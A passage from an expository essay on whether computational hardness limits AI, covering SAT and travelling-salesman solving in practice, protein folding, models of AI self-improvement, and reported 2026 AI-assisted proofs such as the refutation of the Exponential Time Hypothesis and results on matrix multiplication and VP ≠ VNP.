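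How long a machine must wait depends on how well it uses its data and designs its experiments. AI weather models gained their extra accuracy largely from archives that meteorologists already had. Better-designed experiments can also yield far more per trial. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and that each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time could take 999 weeks, or about 19 years. If mixing the compounds doesn't change their effects, a chemist could test half of them together, keep halving whichever group contains the right one, and find it within ten weeks.

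Numbering the compounds in binary is faster still. The chemist prepares ten mixtures at once, one for each binary digit, and puts into each mixture every compound with a 1 in that position. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's number are 1, so the search takes one week, a thousand times faster than the obvious method. No method can guarantee success with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible outcomes.

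The casino can also stop tossing its coin as soon as the evidence is strong enough, in which case it needs about 13,000 tosses on average instead of 27,000. None of these methods shortens the week that a single test takes. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but they need data from longer studies to know whether that sign predicts survival.

Controlling a system can also replace predicting it. Nobody can predict which way a broomstick balanced on a fingertip will lean in a minute's time, but a person can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. Someone who could measure the number in the doubling example to ten digits at every step, and nudge it slightly, could keep it close to a chosen path forever. Each step loses one binary digit of information, so they need only one new binary digit per step. Control theorists have proved general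 versions of this result, in which the required rate of measurement depends on how fast errors grow.

Controlling a system requires enough force to change it and measurements that arrive in time to act on. Nobody has enough force to push a hurricane back on course. A doctor can adjust a patient's insulin after each blood test without predicting exactly how the patient will respond, but if a drug causes cancer 20 years later, the doctor finds out too late to correct the dose.

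## If many problems are intractable, can a machine still solve the ones that matter?

A machine can have all the information it needs and still lack the time to work out the answer. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Facebook has the complete list of friendships, but three billion users form about 10²²²⁹ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. This problem is NP-hard, as are tens of thousands of others, including SAT and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities).

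Ramez Naam's main example of such a problem is computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet the calculations are still hard, because even the fastest and crudest methods need four times the work for twice the input. He expects designing a better mind to be at least as hard. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argues that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who can make progress on them need not worry about running out of work, at least for now.

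### From hard problems to weak machines

Neither writer spells out every step between hard problems and limited machines, so Gwern fills them in. In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when the input is small.
3. The best solver therefore handles inputs only slightly larger than other solvers do.
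4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So a superhuman AI would change little, and many of them together would also change little.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each of the first five statements questionable or false. The reconstruction is also stronger than Naam's own argument, since he was mainly denying that a machine could bootstrap itself almost instantly.

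Myhrvold's own examples weaken the argument. He mentions that machines already play chess and Go at a superhuman level, yet Go on boards of any size is NP-hard. In mathematics, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n lines is also NP-hard, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model answered 372 of about 4,000 open problems, using an average of about three hours of computing per result. The model failed on more than 90% of the problems, so Myhrvold is right that mathematicians still have work, but the hardness of proof search in general didn't prevent it from solving those 372.

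### Typical instances

A problem is NP-hard because of its worst inputs, but the inputs people meet in practice can be much easier. SAT is the best example of this.

1. It picks a variable and guesses whether it is true or false.
2. It works out what the guess forces. If a clause requires A, B or C to be true, and A and B are false, then C must be true.
3. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds which guesses caused it, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, and goes back.

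In a 2012 paper that Gwern quotes, Jussi Rintanen turned a standard satellite-planning problem into a formula with 19.9 million variables and 70 million clauses. The number of possible settings of the variables has about six million digits. His planner found a solution in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a guess. It also proved that another planning problem, with 1.12 million variables and 108 million clauses, had no solution.

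Formulas like these are easier than their size suggests because guessing one variable's value can force the values of many others in turn, and because most variables interact directly with only a few others. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check software and computer chips. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow writes that textbooks once treated a proof of NP-hardness as permission to give up, but he now teaches it as a reason to try other approaches.

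The travelling salesman problem has a similar record. In 2006 a team found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 points that a laser had to visit in making a computer chip. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. The team began with an easier problem, in which a tour could include half of one leg and half of another. The best answer to the easier problem can't be longer than the best real tour, so it gives a lower bound on that tour's length. The team then added rules that every real tour obeys but this answer broke, which raised the bound until it equalled the length of a tour they already had. This took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

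### Settling for nearly the best

Few people need the shortest possible tour. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. Their tour was about 7.5 million kilometres long, so the shortest would save at most about 3,600 kilometres. Closing that gap could take an enormous amount of computing, and a delivery company would lose more to traffic than to a gap of that proportion.

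The guarantees available in advance are much weaker. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoly Serdyukov independently found a polynomial-time method whose tour is at most 50% longer than the shortest one, provided that a direct trip is never longer than a detour. The method first connects all the cities with the shortest network. This network is shorter than the best tour, because removing one leg from that tour still leaves every city connected. The method then links the cities that have an odd number of links in pairs, chosen to keep the total length of the new links as small as possible. The best tour passes through these cities in some order, and linking alternate neighbours in that order gives two ways to pair them, the shorter of which is at most half the length of the tour. Every city now has an even number of links, so a traveller can follow each link once and skip cities already visited.

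Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) reports that nobody improved on this guarantee until 2020, when it fell from 1.5 to 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶ times the best length. On the world tour, that lowers the guaranteed maximum length by far less than the width of a proton. In practice, programs already came about a thousand times closer to the best length than the 50% guarantee requires.

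### Randomness, structure and easier questions

Random choices can help even with NP-hard problems. Uwe Schöning's 1999 method for 3-SAT starts from a random setting of all n variables. While some clause is false, it flips one of that clause's three variables at random. Any solution must disagree with the current setting on at least one of the three, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of getting closer to that solution. After 3n flips, the method starts again from a new random setting. It needs around (4/3)ⁿ attempts, which is 3 × 10¹² for 100 variables, compared with 10³⁰ settings to try one by one. It can miss a solution, but enough attempts make that less likely than a hardware fault.

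Special structure can help far more. One example is the problem of packing a bag with the most valuable goods it can carry. With 100 items, there are about 10³⁰ possible selections. But if the weights are whole numbers of grams and the bag holds ten kilograms, a program can keep a table of the best value found so far for each total weight and update it as it considers each item. That takes about a million steps. The general problem is still NP-hard because the weights could be specified to 50 decimal places, which would make the table far too large, but weights rarely need that precision in practice.

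Designers may also be able to replace a hard problem with an easier one. If a warehouse robot can't recognise its surroundings as well as a person does, it can read barcodes on the floor instead. Gwern considers such substitutions more important in practice than better algorithms, and they are easy to overlook if one treats the problems as fixed.

### Protein folding

Naam's exponentially hard problems include some important cases of protein folding, so protein folding is a good test of his argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that even a simplified version of the problem is NP-hard. It treats the protein as a string of beads on a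 three-dimensional grid, where one of the two kinds of bead avoids water, and the task is to find the fold that brings the most water-avoiding beads together.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a blind test that compared predicted protein structures with ones that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error was about one ångström, roughly the size of an atom, and the next best method's was nearly three times as large. Within two years DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

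Berger and Leighton's theorem still holds, but it covers every possible string of beads, including strings built to encode a difficult puzzle. Natural proteins are a special selection, because evolution tends to discard chains that don't fold reliably. Many natural proteins fold in well under a second, and there is no reason to think that molecules can solve NP-hard problems that quickly.

AlphaFold 2 also uses information that the theorem doesn't take into account. It learned from about 170,000 known structures, and it compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, so the comparison reveals which parts of the chain lie close together. The method is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and many proteins have no single fixed shape to predict. AlphaFold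 2 doesn't calculate the quantum mechanics of a molecule, so Naam's point about exact chemistry stands, but biologists mostly wanted to know the shapes of proteins.

### Do small advantages stay small?

If a task really does take exponential time, the claim that the best solver handles only slightly larger inputs is partly true. A thousandfold speedup adds only about ten variables to an exhaustive search, but a better method multiplies the manageable size. Schöning's method can handle about 120 variables in the number of steps that exhaustive search needs for 50, ignoring the work within each attempt. A more intelligent machine would presumably look for better methods as well as faster chips.

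Small differences in performance can also bring large rewards. Gwern calculates from 2016 ratings that the best chess program would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Ignoring draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent gains a lot by cutting costs by one or two per cent. Advantages can also accumulate. An investor who earns one percentage point more than a rival every year has about 60% more money after 50 years.

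These examples all involve competition or compounding, but some tasks involve neither. A city that shortens its water pipes by 1% saves about 1% of the pipe. So the claim that slightly better solutions bring slightly greater rewards is true of some tasks but badly wrong about others, and we can't use complexity theory to tell which.

Gwern makes a more general comparison with animals. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's, but people are arguably not 113 times better than cats at any task both perform. Returns to extra neurons may well have been diminishing all along, yet humans still came to dominate the planet. Software has the further advantage that people can copy it. Producing a human Go champion takes millions of children trying the game and at least 15 years of training for the best of them, whereas running a second copy of a champion program takes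 only another computer.

### Where the ways round fail

Solvers do badly when an input has no structure to exploit. The usual example is random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.27 clauses per variable. About half of these formulas have no solution, but current solvers can't prove that once there are about a thousand variables. The same solvers can handle formulas from industry with millions of variables. People can also deliberately choose hard inputs, as cryptographers do when they design ciphers.

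Typical inputs can be hard, depending on where they come from. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites programs, to strengthen a result of this kind for Max-Cut. In this problem, the points of a network must be split into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Subject to an unproved assumption, they show limits on how tight an upper bound any efficient algorithm can certify for the largest cut in a random network where every point has three links or every point has four.

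Approximation has limits too. In 3-SAT, a random setting has a 7/8 chance of making each clause true, because only one of the eight ways to set its three variables makes it false. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that finding a setting that satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of the clauses is NP-hard in the worst case, even when all the clauses can be true at once. Sarkar (2022), in *Unique Games*, notes that Håstad won the Gödel Prize for this line of work. It developed from the PCP theorem, which Sarkar describes as the foundation of most results on approximation.

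For other problems the limit is much closer to a perfect answer. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera on at least one end of every street. Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026) gives a limit for networks in which no more than three streets meet at a junction. If a polynomial-time method always kept the number of cameras below 145/144 times the minimum, by some fixed margin, P would equal NP. So if P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee an answer closer than about 0.7% above the minimum, a gap that probably wouldn't matter to most cities.

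### The Unique Games theorem

For many problems, nobody knew until 2026 exactly where approximation becomes hard. The answer depended on a conjecture about unique games that Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, the player colours the points of a network, and each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. A rule might pair red with blue, blue with green, and green with red. If a colouring that satisfies all the rules exists, it is easy to find. The player colours one point, follows the rules from link to link, and tries another colour for the first point if that fails.

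This stops working once a few rules have to be broken, because a single broken rule makes every colour after it wrong. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which 99% of the rules can hold from networks in which at most 1% can. He conjectured the same for any upper percentage below 100 and any lower percentage above 0. Researchers were about halfway to a proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018). In January 2026 the computer scientist William Gasarch still expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years, as he recalls in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026).

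OpenAI published a proof on 6 October 2026, one of the results announced in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) explains that the proof translates 3-SAT formulas into unique games in polynomial time. If the formula has a solution, nearly all the rules of the game can hold at once, and if it has none, hardly any can. An algorithm that could distinguish the two kinds of game would therefore solve 3-SAT. The Lean version has 475 files and reproves the PCP theorem from scratch.

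Max-Cut is thought to be intractable to solve exactly, but machines can find good approximate solutions. The goal is to divide a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Tossing a coin to place each point cuts half the links on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time method that does much better.

1. Give each point an arrow of length one, in a space with many dimensions.
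2. Turn the arrows to make the sum of (1 − cos θ)/2 over all links as large as possible, where θ is the angle between the two arrows of a link. A computer can do this efficiently. The total is at least the size of the best cut, because any cut corresponds to arrows that all point in one of two opposite directions.
3. Slice the space in half through the centre at random, and put the points whose arrows lie on the same side into the same group. This separates two linked points with a probability of θ/180°.

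The worst angle is about 134°, where a link adds 0.845 to the total in step 2 but has only a 0.742 chance of being cut. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.878, so on average the method cuts at least 87.8% as many links as the best possible cut.

Earlier researchers had shown that no efficient algorithm could guarantee more than this if Khot's conjecture was true, as *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra extended the result to every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many simple constraints as possible at once. OpenAI's proof of the conjecture means these results no longer depend on assuming it. According to the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, in a message quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), OpenAI's release also includes direct proofs of these results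 that bypass the conjecture.

However, the 0.878 limit describes only the worst networks. If 99% of the links in a network can be cut, Goemans and Williamson's method cuts at least 93.6% on average. If no point has more than d links, Buhai and colleagues show that an efficient method can always beat 0.878 by a small amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d. Unique games themselves are easy on expander networks, in which every group of points has many links to the rest, as *unique games a three act play* (2010) explains. The new proof also does not show how large a network must be before the difficulty appears. Xie notes that the number of colours grows like a tower of exponents as the permitted error shrinks.

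All these results also assume that P and NP differ. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow judges that none of OpenAI's October results brought a proof of this closer.

### What hardness can tell us

Adams thinks people should discuss AI's limits in terms of hardness, which has an exact meaning and applies to every solver, however clever. He objects that "intelligence" has no technical definition from which anyone could prove theorems. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence is a partial exception, although nobody can compute it. Adams wants anyone who proposes drastic measures against AI to argue from something at least as rigorous as complexity theory.

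Adams is right that people who talk about a godlike machine often don't ask what it would have to compute. If P and NP differ, no machine can quickly find the best answer to every scheduling or routing problem, and the Unique Games theorem extends this to many approximate answers. Hardness is also a good guide when a person chooses the input. Adams uses cryptography as his model for this reason, and it suits his proposal to contain AI with hard problems.

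But he also expects AI to be limited by problems that occur naturally, and the evidence is against him. His three examples are the travelling salesman, SAT and the packing problem, all of which companies solve every day at useful sizes. A hard problem limits a machine only if the machine has to solve that exact problem, on an input that is actually hard, and there is no other way to achieve the same goal.

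### Does difficulty stop self-improvement?

Naam's calculation about self-improvement doesn't depend on any problem being NP-hard. He assigns the team that built the first AI an ability of 1 and assumes that designing a mind of ability N takes N² units of work. An AI with an ability of 2 does two units of work in the time the team took to do one. In that time it can design a mind of ability √2, or about 1.41, which is only 70% of its own. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, which would produce a mind with 100% of its ability.

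In a second post, Naam used a reader's spreadsheet with a more generous starting point, in which a mind of ability 1 can create one of ability 2. If the difficulty of creating a mind of ability N grows with N², a mind of ability I can create one of ability 2√I. The first five abilities are 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and later ones never exceed 4. Naam concluded that almost any difficulty steeper than linear prevents a runaway.

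A machine at this ceiling would still be four times as capable as the team that built it. Gwern points out that the original proposals of an intelligence explosion never required it to continue without limit. It would matter if it stopped well above the human level.

Besides difficulty, the ceiling also comes from the model's assumption that each generation gets the same amount of time and hardware and starts the design again from nothing. In real research, earlier work carries over. Suppose instead that earlier work still counts, that reaching ability N takes N² units of work in total, and that a mind of ability N does 2N units a year on fixed hardware. Going from N to N + 1 then takes 2N + 1 units, which the machine completes in a year because it improves as it works. Its ability rises by 1 every year without a ceiling, although each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

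The machine can progress faster if it also gets more hardware. With N² difficulty, each doubling of ability takes four times as much work as the last. If the machine's hardware doubles whenever its ability does, it works four times as fast after each doubling, so every doubling takes the same time and its ability grows exponentially.

| Total work to reach ability N | Ceiling in Naam's model | Extra hardware per doubling of ability, for steady exponential growth |
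|---|---|---|
| N | none | none |
| N² | 4 | 2 times |
| N³ | 2.8 | 4 times |
| eᴺ | 3.1 | an ever larger multiple |

If difficulty grows exponentially, as in the last row, Naam is right that progress must slow unless the hardware supply grows extraordinarily fast. In the other rows, the outcome depends on how much hardware better AI can obtain, and limits on power and chips eventually restrict that.

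No theorem establishes which row is right. A hardness proof requires an exact problem, with defined inputs and criteria for a correct answer, and "design a more capable mind" has neither. Even if someone found an exact version and proved it NP-hard, the proof would cover only the worst case, and an AI developer needs just one design that works.

People can measure how quickly research gets harder, though the result depends on what they count. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Chip density rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so although research became much harder, density still grew roughly as the fifth power of the effort put in. We can't infer the exponent for AI from this, because a chip twice as dense doesn't make its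 designers twice as productive. We would have to measure how much more research a better model gets done on the same hardware, and how much more research the next improvement then takes.

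## What do asymptotic results say about problems of real size?

In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjectured limit that researchers had relied on since 1999. No practical problem became easier, because the hypothesis and its refutation are both asymptotic, and the new algorithms are faster only on inputs larger than any computer could store.

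### What the hypothesis stated

Trying every setting of the n variables in a 3-SAT formula takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster algorithms have existed since at least 1985, when Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published one that Cook describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). The 2019 record in the table comes from Gaspers's lecture *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2019).

| Method | Steps, roughly | For 100 variables |
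|---|---|---|
| Trying every setting | 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer, 1985 | 1.618ⁿ | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Schöning's random method, 1999 | 1.333ⁿ | 3.1 × 10¹² |
| Best random method in 2019 | 1.307ⁿ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ |

Each new method lowered the base of the exponential running time, from 2 to 1.618 and then further. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that the base can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Their conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

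Nobody ever had a value for c, the constant in ETH's bound of 2^(cn) steps for a formula with n variables. If c were 0.001, the bound for a formula with 1,000 variables would be only two steps. So even while most specialists believed ETH, it set no minimum number of steps for a formula of any particular size.

A stronger version, SETH, is the hypothesis that the best possible base approaches 2 as the permitted clause length grows, so that no algorithm beats exhaustive search by much on formulas with long clauses.

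Researchers used both hypotheses to show that other problems were hard. Lance Fortnow gives examples on the blog Computational Complexity. If ETH is true, nobody can find k mutual friends among n people much faster than by checking every group of k. If SETH is true, certain tasks that compare every pair of n items need about n² steps. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk derived a similar bound for counting the single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues wrote in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that "hundreds if not thousands" of lower bounds rested on ETH.

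*On the Strong Exponential*, an undated talk, takes what it calls the minority view that SETH is false, and jokes that the speaker has no chance of being proved wrong in their lifetime. A proof of SETH would also show that P differs from NP.

### The refutation

An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). That is roughly ten million words. OpenAI's model reached a similar result independently, in a preprint that *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) dates to 17 October, and OpenAI announced it on the 26th. Both companies also produced Lean proofs. Their algorithms count the settings that make a formula true, which is harder than finding out whether there are any, and they take

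2^(O(n × log log n / √log n)) steps.

The exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √log n, and that fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any positive c, the exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, which is what 2^o(n) in Anthropic's title means. This makes ETH false, and because the algorithms work for any fixed clause length, SETH is false too.

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published another, an elementary proof of 18 pages, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own.

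### How the algorithm works

Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that Anthropic's method turns the formula into a sum over a network. Roughly, it divides the clauses into K groups, where each pair of groups shares some variables. Each group has a table showing, for every setting of its shared variables, how many ways its own clauses can all be true. For each setting of all the shared variables, the method multiplies the matching entries from the tables, then adds up these products to count the solutions.

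Three groups are enough to show how this can beat exhaustive search. If each pair of groups shares λ variables, which have N = 2^λ possible settings, exhaustive search adds up N³ products one by one. But each table is an N × N matrix, and multiplying the matrices gives the same total. Fast methods can do that in about N^2.25 steps, which makes the exponent 25% smaller.

With more groups, the algorithm has to ensure that any two groups agree on the variables they share. It replaces this requirement with a sum of simpler terms, some positive and some negative, that cancel out wherever the groups disagree. Each term takes little computation if the algorithm merges the groups in the right order. It then repeats this replacement on the merged groups.

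Each round squares the number of groups and divides the exponent by about √2, so halving the exponent takes two rounds. If the method starts with 16 groups, the first halving needs 65,536 groups, the second needs 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the third needs about 10⁷⁷. This is why the running time contains √log n, and why the method is useless in practice.

### When does it start to win?

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculates how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every setting. The algorithm has two versions. By his calculation, the version that achieves the running time above tries every setting on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The other does so below about 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The number 2^131,071 has 39,457 digits, while the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

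An algorithm that avoids exhaustive search can still be slower than older methods. Majdoddin calculates the problem size at which the new algorithms become faster than the best older ones.

| Algorithm and type of 3-SAT formula | Size at which it overtakes older methods |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's, as many clauses as variables | about 2^(4.4 × 10¹⁰) clauses |
| Anthropic's, as many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses |
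| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | 2⁴²⁰ clauses |
| Anthropic's, any formula | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables |
| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |

Even the smallest of these sizes is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also shows that no algorithm built on Anthropic's general plan can win on all 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however much anyone improves the details, so a usable version would need a new idea.

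If the constant hidden by the O in the running time is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the new algorithm takes about 2^(0.97n) steps for a million variables, compared with about 2^(0.39n) for the 2019 record of 1.307ⁿ. Under these assumptions, the new algorithm becomes faster only at around 2⁵⁶⁰ variables. Engineers with large formulas to solve will keep using existing solvers, which exploit structure in the formulas.

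### What happened to the results that relied on ETH?

A result derived from a false hypothesis may still be true. Fortnow points out that the new algorithms don't improve on the best exact methods for the travelling salesman problem, which still take about 2ⁿ steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables for the algorithms to help.

*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists some problems that do get asymptotically faster algorithms, including vertex cover, the general version of the street-camera problem. But if the chosen junctions must also form a connected network, the natural translation uses about n log n variables. Multiplying that by log log n / √log n gives an exponent larger than n, so the resulting bound is no better than exhaustive search.

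Brunner and colleagues repair many of the old results with a weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It holds that no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't violate it, because they divide the exponent by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n.

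The repaired results are only slightly weaker. For the shortest tour of n points on a plane, ETH ruled out any method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n. The older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. Brunner and colleagues contrast this small loss with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

Finer distinctions are lost, though. In one problem, a solver has to pick one item from each of k rows of k items so that all the choices are compatible. There are kᵏ possible selections, and ETH implied that no method could be much faster than trying them all. The Satisfiability Hypothesis does not rule out a method that takes 2ᵏ steps, which for k = 20 would be about a million instead of 10²⁶. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) looks for running-time bounds that rest on a different assumption. Brunner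 and colleagues have already discussed which weaker hypotheses could replace theirs if it fails too.

### Multiplying matrices

Neural networks spend most of their computation on matrix multiplication. The textbook method for two n × n matrices uses n multiplications for each of the n² numbers in the answer, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on larger matrices split into four blocks each, and repeating it on blocks within blocks brings the total to about n^2.81 steps.

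The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n at which the time to multiply two n × n matrices can grow, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than every power of n. Aaronson reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that OpenAI showed on 6 October that ω is at most 9/4, and on 24 November that it is exactly 9/4. He had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω was 2, which would have meant that multiplying matrices takes about as long as writing down the answer.

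Many of the matrices in GPT-3 had 12,288 rows, so n = 10,000 is a realistic size.

| Growth | Steps for n = 10,000, if all constant factors are 1 |
|---|---|
| n³ (textbook) | 10¹² |
| n^2.81 (Strassen) | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| n^2.25 (the limit) | 10⁹ |

On these figures the best method would be a thousand times faster than the textbook one, but that assumes equal constant factors, and they are never equal. If each n^2.25 term takes C times as long as an n³ term, the new method is faster only when n is larger than C^(4/3). If C is 1,000, the two methods take the same time at n = 10,000. If C is a trillion, they take the same time at n = 10¹⁶, where a single matrix has 10³² entries. The methods that set records for ω in the decades before 2026 all had constants far too large for practical use.

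AI chips multiply matrices by the textbook method. An H100 has dedicated circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the results. Strassen's method saves one multiplication in eight at each level, but it needs 18 additions of blocks instead of four. The chip also has to store and fetch the intermediate blocks, which can take far more energy than the arithmetic. Adding numbers before multiplying them increases rounding errors, which matters when each number has only 8 or 16 bits. Strassen's method still gives modest gains on some very large matrices.

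Fast matrix multiplication does not help when a language model generates text for a single user. The model multiplies each matrix by one column of numbers, and it has to read all n² entries whatever method it uses. The 9/4 limit covers exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, so designers can also avoid it, for example by building networks whose matrices are mostly zeros.

### Algorithms for impossible sizes

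Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it is faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large to exist. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps. Their proof applies to numbers of roughly 2^(7 × 10³⁸) bits or more.

An improvement can also be too small to matter for inputs of any size. On 23 November, three researchers posted an algorithm, largely devised by GPT-6.2 Astra, for finding the network of least total weight that connects a set of points. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the algorithm removes a factor called the inverse Ackermann function from the running time. This solved a famous old problem, but the factor never exceeds 4 for any input that could exist.

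Some asymptotic improvements are very useful in practice. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about N log N steps instead of N². For a million samples, it takes 20 million steps instead of a trillion, and engineers have relied on it since the 1960s. OpenAI proved in November that the minimum number of simple arithmetic operations needed for the transform is close to N√log N. For a million samples, this would save a further factor of about 4.5 if the constants were equal, but a larger constant could easily cancel that gain.

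### VP ≠ VNP

In 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. It compares two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n grid, both combine n! products, each with one number from every row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them.

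The determinant is easy, because a program can simplify the grid by subtracting multiples of one row from another without changing the result. That takes about n³ steps. Subtracting rows changes the permanent, and the best known methods for computing it take about 2ⁿ steps. Permanents are useful for counting. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 if that worker can do that job and 0 if not, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

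Valiant conjectured that no sequence of additions and multiplications whose length is polynomial in n can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on 23 November 2026, less than four hours apart. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) ("After the Riemann hypothesis, the algebraic version of P ≠ NP is proved"). From what Aaronson had understood a day later, both proofs compress the computation and finish with diagonalisation, the method Turing used for the halting problem.

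Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations for an n × n grid is exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω stands for an unknown constant factor. OpenAI's bound is slightly lower. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is natural, Anthropic's bound for a 100 × 100 grid is about 2,100 operations, fewer than the grid's 10,000 entries. With the same assumptions, the bound exceeds n³ only for grids with more than 500 billion rows. The true number of operations may well be close to 2ⁿ, or about 10³⁰ for the 100 × 100 grid, but nobody has proved this.

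The theorem also applies only to exact answers. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a polynomial-time randomized method that approximates the permanent to any desired accuracy if no entry is negative. Some exact questions are also easy. Changing a plus sign to a minus doesn't affect whether a total is odd or even, so the determinant is odd exactly when the number of ways to assign the jobs is odd.

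### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP remained open in early December 2026. The proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle it, because an ordinary program can do more than add and multiply. It can also inspect single digits and use them to determine its next step. Varun Kanade of Oxford told *New Scientist* that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods, as reported by 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* ("Two AI companies publish proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day"). An Axios article about unpublished results also treated the problem as unsolved on 28 November (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

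Aaronson had been 97% confident that P ≠ NP. The refutation of ETH lowered this to 95%, and the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96%. These small changes seem about right. ETH would have implied P ≠ NP, so its refutation is slight evidence against P ≠ NP, but the new 3-SAT algorithms are still far from polynomial time. Aaronson's expectations about when a proof would come changed much more, and by 25 November he felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

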